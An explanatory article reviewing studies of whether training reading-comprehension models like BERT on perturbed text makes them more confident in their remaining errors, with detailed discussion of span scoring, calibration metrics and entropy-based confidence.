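# Training on perturbed text and the confidence of reading-comprehension models in their errors

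## Reading comprehension, perturbed text and calibration

In machine learning, reading comprehension means answering a question about a given passage of text. Models that do this well on clean passages often fail when someone swaps letters for lookalikes, replaces words with near neighbours or adds an irrelevant sentence. A common remedy is to alter the training passages in similar ways before training starts. This can reduce the number of wrong answers, but some remain. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) reported that a model trained on altered text is more confident in the answers it still gets wrong, even on questions where human annotators disagreed. Confidence here is a number computed from the model's output probabilities and meant to express how sure the model is of its answer.

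People use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept. In the simplest case, an operator picks a threshold, and the system shows only the answers whose confidence reaches it. If a wrong answer falls below the threshold, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and 10 of those wrong answers reach the threshold. If retraining on altered text reduces the errors to 20 but 15 of them now reach it, the user sees more wrong answers even though the model is more accurate.

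Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured how much misplaced confidence can weaken a filter of this sort. They trained a model on one question-answering dataset and tested it on an even mixture of that dataset and an unfamiliar one, repeating the test with five unfamiliar datasets. With the probability of its top answer as the confidence score, the model could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers right. It could have answered 75% at the same accuracy if every right answer had received a higher confidence score than every wrong one. The researchers attributed the gap to the model's overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Altered text differs from the training data in another way, so these figures do not apply to it, but confident errors would get past the filter there too.

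Confident errors also harm users who read the confidence scores themselves. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a simulated system's confidence in each of 60 answers and bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. One group saw confidence that tracked correctness throughout. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 like the first ten. The first group bet 7 cents on average and correctly judged 89% of the answers, while the second bet 5 cents and correctly judged 78%. When the researchers varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no statistically clear effect, but three or more did, and bets were still low after question 40.

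Participants who saw five correct answers given with low confidence later earned 4.2 cents a question, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 with no disturbance. The two kinds of miscalibration therefore differed little in their effect, and *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) likewise reports that overconfident and underconfident systems both lowered trust in predictions whose accuracy had not changed. The claim that confident errors hurt most is thus somewhat less secure for a human reader than for a filter, where it is plainly true.

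### How a model picks a span

Wu and colleagues studied span-based reading comprehension, where the answer must be an unbroken run of words from the passage. In an example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a passage on weather explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the correct span is "gravity".

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Its development and test questions each have at least two additional answers, which later make a comparison with human disagreement possible. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) instead started with 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, then gathered the evidence documents independently.

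*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of the same name that learns from books and Wikipedia by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning then trains all of its parameters further on labelled examples of one task, such as SQuAD. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) describes ELMo, which represents each word as a function of the entire sentence around it. Researchers feed these representations into a separate task model, which in Wu and colleagues' experiments was a question-answering network called BiDAF. Both model families are old and small by present standards.

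None of these models needs a list of candidate answers. BERT, for instance, gives every word in the passage a score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. The network first turns word $i$ into a vector $T_i$, which depends on the question and on the rest of the passage. Fine-tuning adds a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is the start score of word $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

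$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The sum runs over all words in the passage. The same formula with $E$ in place of $S$ gives the end probabilities. A span from word $i$ to word $j$ has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. This is also the span with the largest product of start and end probabilities, because adding scores in the exponent multiplies the probabilities. Fine-tuning increases the log-probabilities of the annotated start and end.

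If we consider only the words "falls under gravity" and their start scores are 1, 2 and 4, the exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Raising the score of "gravity" to 6 increases its probability to about 0.98. The answer is still "gravity", so confidence can change a lot without changing accuracy.

The probabilities also add up to 1 whatever the passage contains. A word can get a probability of 0.98 even if nothing in the passage answers the question, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the words' scores. For a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues had to add an extra position for "no answer".

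The model therefore outputs two lists of probabilities, one for the answer's start and one for its end, and getting a single confidence number from them requires choosing a formula. Wu and colleagues chose one based on entropy, a measure of how widely a list of probabilities spreads. The start and end predictions can also be inconsistent. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages and found that in 5% of one BiDAF model's failures, the predicted answer was longer than 29 words, the length of the longest answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts start and end independently, and the added sentence could change the predicted end without changing the start.

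### Three uses of the word "adversarial"

Researchers use "adversarial" for at least three practices, and results about one of them may say little about another.

Perturbed training, also called noise augmentation, means altering passages before training on them in the ordinary way. The changes can be to characters, words or whole sentences, and are usually meant to leave the right answer the same. Jia and Liang's added sentences are an example of such changes. One of their passages reports that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When they appended a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a BiDAF system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

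Jia and Liang then generated a distracting sentence for each training passage and trained a BiDAF model on the original and altered passages together. On test passages with the same kind of distractor, its F1 score (word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100) was 70.4, against 34.8 for a model trained only on clean text. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the clean-text model 34.3. They suggest that the retrained model had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A model that makes fewer errors after training on perturbed text may therefore have learned little more than how to handle one alteration procedure.

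Adversarial training in the strict sense has no fixed set of altered passages. At each step it searches for the alteration that raises the current model's loss the most, and trains on that. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce; it is high when the right answer gets a low probability. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, give the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

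$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a training example with its correct label, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the alterations to $x$ that the rules permit, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The inner maximisation selects the permitted alteration with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the two together as a saddle-point problem.

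For images, the inner search takes fairly little computation. Pixel values vary continuously, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change them, and a tiny change leaves a picture of the same thing. Words are discrete, with nothing between "Prague" and "Chicago", so a search has to try substitutions and run the model on each. Some of Jia and Liang's procedures could take thousands of model runs for a single example. The search then has to be repeated during training, because the worst alteration may change with every update of the parameters. Many edits also change the meaning of a sentence, and possibly the right answer.

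Researchers reduce the computation by searching among the vectors that represent words, where they can use gradients. The resulting vectors may not correspond to real text, so some methods confine the search to the region between a word's synonyms. The most common approach in language processing, according to Raina and colleagues, is to attack a normally trained model, add the altered examples to the training set and train on the enlarged set. The alterations target a particular model's weak points, but the dataset is fixed once it is built, so this approach is closer to training on perturbed text than to the formula above.

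Adversarially collected data need not contain altered text. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write new questions about existing passages and kept only the questions that a model got wrong. They did this with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, and collected 12,000 questions against each. The questions collected against stronger models were also harder for people. A human checker's F1 score on the test sets fell from 78.5 with BiDAF to 76.9 with BERT and 73.7 with RoBERTa. A model's error on such a question may therefore reflect real difficulty. That explanation is less likely when the only change is a letter that a human reader cannot tell from the original.

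The question about confidence in the remaining errors is about models trained on perturbed text. Wu and colleagues call their procedure "adversarial training", but they perturbed the training data beforehand and did not search for the worst alteration at each step, as min-max training does. Evidence from min-max training therefore applies to their finding only by analogy.

### Calibration and overconfidence

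A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have confidence 0.8: 80 of them should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

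A model is overconfident when its confidence in a set of answers exceeds its accuracy on them. Overconfidence can grow even as accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a five-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The smaller network's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

The usual summary figure, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps with weights according to group size:

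$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose one group holds 100 answers with confidence 0.9, and 75 of them are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is $|0.75 - 0.90| = 0.15$. If the test has 500 answers, the group has a weight of one fifth and adds 0.03 to the ECE. Because the gap is an absolute value, a group with too little confidence also adds to the ECE, so the ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

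With spans, the figure also depends on what counts as right. Kamath and colleagues required an exact match. Bartolo and colleagues, when deciding whether a model had beaten the annotator, accepted any answer whose word overlap with the annotator's exceeded 40%, so "New York City" would pass for "New York". If the looser rule raised the number of right answers from 75 to 85, the gap in the example would shrink from 0.15 to 0.05 with no change in the model. The definition also assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this assumption does not suit questions on which people disagree.

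Calibration demands more of confidence scores than filtering does. Kamath and colleagues note that a filter depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score and the threshold would let the same answers through, but would make a calibrated model badly underconfident.

Calibration also concerns right and wrong answers together. The group of 100 above has 25 wrong answers at confidence 0.9. A perfectly calibrated group of the same size and confidence would still have ten wrong answers. A plot of only the errors would show wrong answers at 0.9 in both cases. To tell whether the model is overconfident, a reader also needs the number of right answers at that confidence.

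## The experiment that raised the question

Wu and colleagues set out to compare how different alterations to a passage mislead reading-comprehension models. They posted the study in 2020 and published it at a conference the next year as *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021). The abstract lists five main findings, including that replacing words causes more high-confidence errors than the other alterations do. The claim that more perturbed training makes a model more confident in its errors is not among the five. It appears late in the error analysis and rests on a few sentences and four scatter plots.

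### The altered passages and the training sets

The alteration least noticeable to a human reader replaced 25% of the characters in a passage with look-alikes from elsewhere in Unicode, the standard catalogue of computer characters. For example, a Cyrillic "а" might replace a Latin "a". Security researchers call this technique, which is used in phishing and spam, a homograph attack.

For the word-level version, Wu and colleagues replaced a random 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. The replacement ignores the rest of the sentence, so in a passage on physics, "forces" became "troops" and "microscopic" became "insects". They chose 25% for both characters and words because a performance curve in earlier experiments by Heigold and colleagues flattened at that level.

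At the sentence level, a paraphrasing system built on machine translation rewrote every sentence in the passage except those containing the answer, changing "connection" to "link", for instance. The character and word replacements also left the answer unchanged, so the correct span always appeared in the passage with its original spelling.

They built four training sets for each type of alteration. "None" is clean, "half" has half its examples altered, "full" has all of them altered, and "both" joins the complete clean set to a complete altered copy. They tested every model on fully altered text, so models trained on "none" had not been exposed to the alteration before the test.

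Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of model, BiDAF with ELMo representations and BERT, on SQuAD and on the Wikipedia portion of TriviaQA. For BERT, they downloaded a large checkpoint (a saved set of trained parameters) that had already been fine-tuned on SQuAD, and trained it for two more epochs, or passes through the data, in each setting. Even the "full" model had therefore learned the task on clean SQuAD passages before it saw altered ones. The "both" model also got twice as many examples per epoch, so it saw each question four more times, while the others saw it two more times. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this means the "both" setting is not directly comparable.

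### What happened to the errors

The table gives the number of wrong answers on altered test passages, except in the baseline column, which gives the number for a model trained and tested on clean text.

| Model and dataset | Alteration | Baseline | None | Half | Full | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD | Characters | 1,732 | 4,028 | 1,931 | 1,856 | 2,176 |
| BERT, SQuAD | Words | 1,732 | 2,981 | 2,858 | 2,941 | 2,876 |
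| BERT, SQuAD | Paraphrase | 1,732 | 1,766 | 1,951 | 1,966 | 1,951 |
| BiDAF with ELMo, SQuAD | Characters | 3,732 | 7,879 | 3,115 | 3,794 | 2,911 |
| BiDAF with ELMo, SQuAD | Words | 3,732 | 5,039 | 4,855 | 4,832 | 4,730 |
| BERT, TriviaQA | Characters | 6,089 | 7,608 | 5,908 | 5,880 | 5,963 |
| BERT, TriviaQA | Words | 6,089 | 6,575 | 6,796 | 6,890 | 6,823 |

Wu and colleagues do not give the number of test questions, but other figures in the study imply roughly 10,500 for SQuAD. On that estimate, look-alike characters raised BERT's error rate from about 16% to 38%, and training on fully altered text lowered it to about 18%. Character errors fell by roughly half in all three perturbed settings.

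Perturbed training barely changed the number of word errors. The best result for BERT on SQuAD was 2,858 errors, 4% fewer than without perturbed training, and on TriviaQA word errors increased. Paraphrasing harmed the SQuAD model so little that perturbed training had almost nothing to correct, and the training added nearly 200 errors. Wu and colleagues report no statistically significant results for words or paraphrases, but they do not name a test.

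They attribute the recovery on altered characters to the way both models process unfamiliar words. BERT splits them into pieces, and ELMo reads their characters. The type of alteration probably helps too, since each look-alike replaces a particular letter and a model can learn to reverse the substitution. When a whole word is replaced, such as "microscopic" with "insects", the altered text contains no clue to the original.

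Some of the recovery may have come from the answer standing out from the text around it, because it keeps its original characters. If a quarter of all letters change at random, the ten letters of "Nobel Prize" have about a 6% chance of all surviving. A model trained on such passages could learn to favour stretches without look-alikes, which would help it in the test without making it better at reading the passage. The ELMo counts fit this explanation. After training in the half and both settings, that model made fewer errors on altered passages (3,115 and 2,911) than its clean counterpart made on clean ones (3,732). BERT's error count also fell below its baseline on TriviaQA, but not on SQuAD. Wu and colleagues did not test for such a clue, and the counts alone are not enough to establish that the models used one. If BERT did, it could have been very confident in a wrong span because the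 span's letters were intact.

They also tried a vote among the none, half and full models, keeping each word that appeared in at least two of their answers. On TriviaQA, this cut the character errors to 3,935. On SQuAD, BERT's vote made 2,509 character errors, more than either the half or the full model made alone.

In a separate trial, the researchers made paraphrasing more damaging. For 1,000 SQuAD questions, they removed words from the passage one at a time to see which removals most reduced the model's confidence in a right answer or raised it in a wrong one. They then barred the paraphraser from using the five most influential words. The F1 score fell from 89.96 to 84.55. They report no training on these paraphrases, so the trial does not show whether training on perturbed text changes confidence.

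### What happened to the confidence

The confidence score in the study runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the start and end probabilities concentrate on few words. Wu and colleagues compared it across models, alterations and training sets.

BERT was less confident in its errors than the ELMo model, which the paper presents as desirable. The comparison is rough because the probabilities of all words were available for the ELMo model, but only those of the chosen start and end words were available for BERT. The rest had to be approximated.

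Among models trained on clean text, character perturbations caused the most uncertainty. After perturbed training, word perturbations produced the most high-confidence errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone who wants a model to be confidently wrong should alter words. But word perturbations also left more errors overall, with 2,941 in the full setting for BERT on SQuAD against 1,856 for characters. We would expect more errors to include more confident ones, even if the typical error were no more confident. Comparing the share of errors above some confidence level would show whether the errors themselves were more confident, but the written findings don't include those shares.

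The claim about the amount of perturbed training data comes from the four scatter plots, one for each training set. They show the wrong answers of the BERT models on SQuAD with character perturbation, and plot agreement among the human annotators against the model's confidence. Confidence in these errors ranged between 0 and 1 in the none and half settings, but was above 0.8 in the full and both settings. Wu and colleagues conclude that "training with more perturbed data leads to more confident models".

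They also observed that the models were generally confident even where the annotators were not. This was noticeable in all four settings, including the clean one, so perturbed training did not introduce the models' confidence where humans disagreed.

The ranges differ greatly, but a range gives little information about the typical error. In an invented example, 90% of the none model's errors have a confidence of 0.9 and the other 10% average 0.4, so its average confidence on errors is 0.85. A full model with every error at 0.9 would be only slightly more confident on average, although its plot would look very different. If the none model's errors were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average would be 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the full model. Wu and colleagues report no averages, so both cases fit their description.

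A filter that accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 would accept all 1,856 of the full model's errors. The none model's errors span a wider range of confidence, but there are 4,028 of them, so the filter would accept more errors from the none model if more than 46% of them reached 0.8. The half model made 1,931 errors, and 96% of them would have to reach 0.8 for the filter to accept as many as it does from the full model. Because the half and full models were almost equally accurate, the half model's wider range is not just a result of having more errors to plot.

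### Whether the altered passages kept their meaning

An error on altered text counts against a model only if the text still supports the original answer. Wu and colleagues had two annotators check this on a random sample of 100 altered SQuAD passages. The annotators could not tell passages with look-alike characters from the originals. Meaning was preserved in 83% of paraphrased passages and 65% of passages with replaced words, whose sentences the annotators noted were often ungrammatical.

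About a third of the word-perturbed passages no longer meant the same thing, but the scoring still required the original answer. In the full setting, BERT made about 1,200 more word-level errors than the clean baseline, equal to about 11% of the test questions. If the change of meaning invalidated the question in a third of the affected passages, or slightly more, that could account for the entire excess. Training on perturbed text could not be expected to remove such errors, and high confidence in them would be less clearly a fault, since the model might even have chosen the span that best fits the altered text.

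The annotators judged the meaning of the passage, though, and a passage can change meaning in one place while a question about another sentence remains answerable. A more direct check would ask people to answer the question from the altered text. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) came closer in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*. They replaced SQuAD passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history and collected 210 cases in which an edit turned at least one model's right answer into a wrong one. Human annotators judged that a person could still find the correct answer in 86% of them. Without a similar figure for the 2021 word replacements, nobody can say how many of the confident word-level errors were real failures of reading.

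This objection largely doesn't apply to the character results, because a person reads the same passage before and after the change. They are therefore the better evidence on confidence. Wu and colleagues plotted confidence against training amount only for these results, not for replaced words or paraphrases, or for the ELMo model or TriviaQA. Their fifth main finding is that conclusions about model behaviour depend on the dataset, so the pattern may not carry over.

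### What the plots leave out

The scatter plots leave out right answers, so they can't show whether the full model's confidence still distinguishes right answers from errors. If its confidence was above 0.8 on nearly every answer, right or wrong, it may have become useless for telling the two apart. But if right answers clustered near 0.99 and errors near 0.85, a suitable threshold would still separate them.

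Some of the same researchers had compared another model's confidence on right and wrong answers, a comparison missing from the robustness study's results for BERT. They used a BiDAF model trained on SQuAD, and reported the results in *CrossCheck* (Arendt, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the visualisation tool that the robustness study used for its error analysis. The model was more confident when it was right across all types of question, and its behaviour varied most on questions beginning with "why". The experiment did not compare amounts of perturbed training, so it cannot replace the missing comparison for BERT, but it does show that the tool could be used to make one.

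In another analysis in the robustness study, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from features such as the type of question, the lengths of the question and answer, the reading level of the passage and the training set. For BERT under character perturbation, the classifier scored 0.77, barely better than the 0.76 from always guessing the more common outcome. The features did not include the model's confidence. If they had, the gain in accuracy would have indicated how well confidence separated errors from right answers, and whether it did so less well after more training on perturbed text.

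They also report no statistical test of the difference in confidence and no repeated training runs. Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained RoBERTa on SQuAD three times and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is high when confidence is low. On clean passages, entropy averaged 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. After they deleted function words such as "the" and "of" from the test inputs, it averaged 3.17, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The F1 score on those same inputs varied by only 0.72 around an average of 61. A model's confidence on altered text can therefore vary between runs even when its accuracy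 is stable.

These figures do not give the margin of error for the 2021 plots, because deleting words is a harsher change than swapping in look-alikes and because the figures cover all answers, not just errors. A gap between "0 to 1" and "above 0.8" may well appear again if the experiment is repeated. But it appeared in two models on each side, with one reported run of each, so chance differences between runs may have contributed to it.

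### The search for a replication

No replication of the confidence result appears to have been published. Wu and colleagues promised to release the tool and interactive notebooks so that others could reproduce their findings. The tool, *CrossCheck* (Arendt, Shaw and colleagues, 2021), is public, and in June 2024 its code repository listed two demonstration notebooks, one on the Iris flower data and one on newsgroup posts. Neither covers the reading-comprehension experiment, so anyone redoing the plots from those materials would have to train the models again.

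Shinoda and colleagues measured confidence on altered SQuAD passages, but unlike the 2021 study, they rewarded models for being unsure when an input was so damaged that people could not reliably answer from it. The 2021 study kept the original answers as training targets for its altered passages, so the models learned to commit to an answer on them.

The 2025 study of Wikipedia edits, which cites the 2021 work, is closer in design. It retrained six models on SQuAD with edited passages added to the clean ones. The benefit was uneven. For a large BERT model, the F1 score on difficult edited passages fell from 70.2 to 67.5 on the first version of SQuAD and rose from 55.0 to 59.5 on the second. The study also tried thirteen artificial alterations of characters and words, some of which helped more than the natural edits. It measured the accuracy of the answers by exact match and word overlap,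 and it reports no confidence scores.

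## How a span model's confidence is computed

In Wu and colleagues' plots, every error of the BERT models trained in the "full" and "both" settings had a confidence above 0.8. This score measures how strongly the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few words, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. For BERT, the researchers also had to fill in most of those probabilities themselves.

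### The entropy score

The score starts from the entropy of the start probabilities. If $s_i$ is the probability that the answer starts at word $i$ of a passage with $n$ words, the entropy is

$$H(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \ln s_i$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when every word is equally likely. Dividing by $\ln n$ gives the normalised entropy $H_n(s)$, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the length of the passage. Wu and colleagues do the same for the end probabilities $e$, average the two results and subtract the average from 1:

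$$C = 1 - \frac{H_n(s) + H_n(e)}{2}$$

They give no worked example, so the figures below for a 120-word passage come from putting illustrative numbers into their formula. For simplicity, the start and end probabilities follow the same pattern in each case.

Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two of 120 words. The entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the maximum is $\ln 120$, or about 4.79, so the normalised entropy is 0.14 and the score is 0.86. The score is high, even though the model favours neither word, because the formula compares the model's entropy with that of an even split across all 120 words. An even split among about 11 words would give a score of 0.5.

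### Filling in BERT's missing probabilities

For BERT, unlike for the ELMo model, Wu and colleagues had only the probabilities of the chosen start and end words. They assumed that the remaining probability was divided equally among all the other words.

BERT's full output would have allowed the exact calculation. The researchers used a library from Hugging Face, whose *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert* has the question-answering model return a start score and an end score for every position. They probably worked from a later output that kept only the chosen answer.

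If the chosen start word has probability $p$, the flat assumption gives the entropy

$$H_{\text{flat}} = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{n-1}$$

For the model that splits its probability evenly between two words, $p$ is 0.5. The approximation spreads the remaining 0.5 over the other 119 words, although all of it belongs to one of them. This raises the entropy from 0.69 to 3.08 and lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.36.

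Spreading the remainder evenly gives the highest entropy possible for a given $p$, so the approximation gives the lowest score consistent with that probability. The error shrinks as $p$ rises. When $p$ is 0.9, the approximate score is 0.83 and the exact score is at most 0.93. When $p$ is 0.99, the two scores differ by no more than about 0.01.

This makes it hard to interpret the finding that BERT was less confident in its errors than the ELMo model was. Even if both models had produced identical probabilities, BERT would have received the lower score wherever the remaining probability was not spread evenly. Some or all of the difference could come from the approximation.

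The exact scores could only have been higher than the approximate ones, so the full and both models still had confidence above 0.8. In a 120-word passage, a score of 0.8 needs a probability of about 0.88 on both the start word and the end word if the two are equal. If they differ, the lower one must still be at least about 0.72. These models had therefore put most of their probability on one wrong span.

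The low scores of the none and half models are less informative. A model that splits its probability evenly among four words has an exact score of 0.71, but the approximation gives it 0.13. Points near the bottom of those two plots therefore show that the chosen words had low probability, but not whether the model spread the rest widely across the text or among a few plausible candidates. With exact scores, many of these points might move up, which would shrink the contrast with the full and both models. The published plots do not contain enough information to tell by how much.

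### From a score to a chance of being right

A calibrated model that splits its probability evenly between two answers, one of them right, would be right half the time. Its exact score of 0.86 would make it look overconfident, and its approximate score of 0.36 underconfident. Neither score can be compared directly with accuracy, so an expected calibration error computed from either would not measure miscalibration.

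Shinoda and colleagues treat the start and end of the span as independent, so the entropy of the whole span is the sum of the start and end entropies. The score $C$ is one minus the ratio of that sum to its maximum. In their experiments the maximum was 11.9, the value when probability is spread evenly over 384 positions, so their average entropies can be converted into scores.

An ordinary BERT model had an average entropy of 3.43 on SQuAD passages with function words deleted and 3.53 on passages with the words shuffled within each sentence. These entropies correspond to confidence scores of 0.71 and 0.70. Confidence was therefore about the same in both tests, but F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 54.2 in the first and 26.5 in the second. On clean passages, the average entropy of 1.38 gives a confidence score of 0.88, and F1 was 88.0. This match is a coincidence that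 could easily be mistaken for good calibration.

Turning such a score into a chance of being right requires questions with known answers that the model did not train on. The simplest method is to count how often answers with a given score are correct. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second model, called a calibrator. It predicts whether an answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset. At 80% accuracy, using the calibrator let the model answer 56% of the questions in their mixed test, compared with 48% using the top probability alone.

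Passage length also affects the entropy score, despite the normalisation. An even split between two words has an exact score of 0.83 in a passage of 60 words and 0.89 in one of 600, because the same entropy is divided by a larger maximum. The approximate score for a probability of 0.9 changes less, from 0.82 to 0.85. Wu and colleagues note that passage lengths in SQuAD and TriviaQA differ vastly, so a cut-off such as 0.8 would have a slightly different meaning in each. Length is unlikely to explain the difference among their four plots, however, because all four models answered questions on the same SQuAD passages and the researchers found no relation between errors and passage length.

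### Other ways to score a span

Kamath and colleagues used the probability of the best span. Software commonly computes this by multiplying the start and end probabilities, as Hugging Face's question-answering tool does, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to find confidence score in QA model in the pipeline module*. The product needs only these two probabilities, which Wu and colleagues had for BERT, so they could have used it without approximation, unlike the entropy score.

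Multiplying the start and end probabilities assumes that the start and end are independent. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020) attributes this assumption to the leading systems of the time. Multiplying can understate confidence when a passage has two good candidates. In the passage with John Elway and the added Jeff Dean, suppose that "John" and "Jeff" each have a start probability of 0.5 and "Elway" and "Dean" each have an end probability of 0.5. Each full name then gets 0.25. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between the long span from "John" to "Dean" and an impossible span that starts at "Jeff" and ends earlier, at "Elway".

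One remedy is a model that scores each possible span as a whole and applies a single softmax to all of them. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) describes such a network and reports that the independence assumptions reduced accuracy. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* also considers models in which the predicted end depends on the start. Either kind of model could give a probability of 0.5 to each name and zero to the stretch between them.

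Researchers can compute an existing model's confidence by adding the start and end scores of each candidate span and applying a softmax to the totals. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) uses this method for models that select spans. For models that generate their answers, it uses beam search, which keeps several likely answers during generation. It then divides the probability of the best candidate by the total probability of all the candidates found. In both cases, the confidence depends on which candidates are included.

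Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, tested two versions of a system that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and then selects a span. The first computed confidence over 100 spans from ten passages, and the second used only the ten best spans from the top passage. The first had an accuracy of 32.9% and an expected calibration error of 0.27, while the second had an accuracy of 34.1% and an error of 0.48. The versions also differed in how they used the passage's own score, so the number of candidates may not account for the whole gap. Still, a choice made after training can make a model look far more miscalibrated.

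Confidence can also be measured as the margin between the two best answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) compares this margin with the top probability in a test where language models choose among given answers. The margin is zero when a model is evenly split between two answers, however many other candidates there are, whereas the exact entropy score barely reflects such a split.

The table shows these measures for two invented cases in a passage of 120 words. In the first, two separate words each have a start and end probability of 0.5. In the second, one word has a start and end probability of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 of each is spread evenly over the other words.

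| Measure | Even split between two words | 0.9 on one word |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy score, exact | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Entropy score, flat approximation | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Start probability times end probability | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Best span, normalised over all possible spans | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Best span, normalised over the ten best spans | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Margin between the two best spans, normalised over all possible spans | 0 | 0.89 |

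Only the exact entropy score ranks the coin toss above the clear favourite. It gives the second model a lower score because the last 10% of its probability is spread over 119 words, even though none of them is a likely answer. A filter using that score would therefore accept the coin toss first. The flat approximation ranks the two correctly because, in a passage of fixed length, it rises with the probability of the chosen words. In this respect, it is a more useful measure of BERT's confidence in a particular answer than the exact score.

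All the measures in the table discard the overall level of the model's scores. Some systems use the raw scores as confidence, for example to choose among answers from several paragraphs. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) found that raw scores could be very unreliable for this. Ordinary training doesn't require scores from different paragraphs to be comparable, so one paragraph's scores can all be higher than another's for no good reason.

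### Confidence stated in words

A language model that writes its answers can also state how sure it is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares three ways of getting Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to do this. The model was tested on 450 short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The clues determine the answer in 150 of the stories. In the other 300, they leave more than one answer possible, so a model that expresses certainty is overconfident.

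In one setting, the model completed a sentence about the object and could write "is" or "might be". In another, it was instructed to reply "I don't know" if the story did not determine the answer. In the last, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. On stories that did not determine the answer, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a confidence score.

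The scoring rules also differed. In the sentence setting, another language model judged whether each reply was certain, and the researchers excluded 61 replies that listed the possibilities or repeated the clues. The 14% is therefore 33 of 239 replies, and would be 11% of all 300. In the abstention setting, any reply without "I don't know" counted as certain. In the numeric setting, only a rating of 5 did, so a 4 counted as suitably unsure. The model did worst in the numeric setting even though this rule was lenient.

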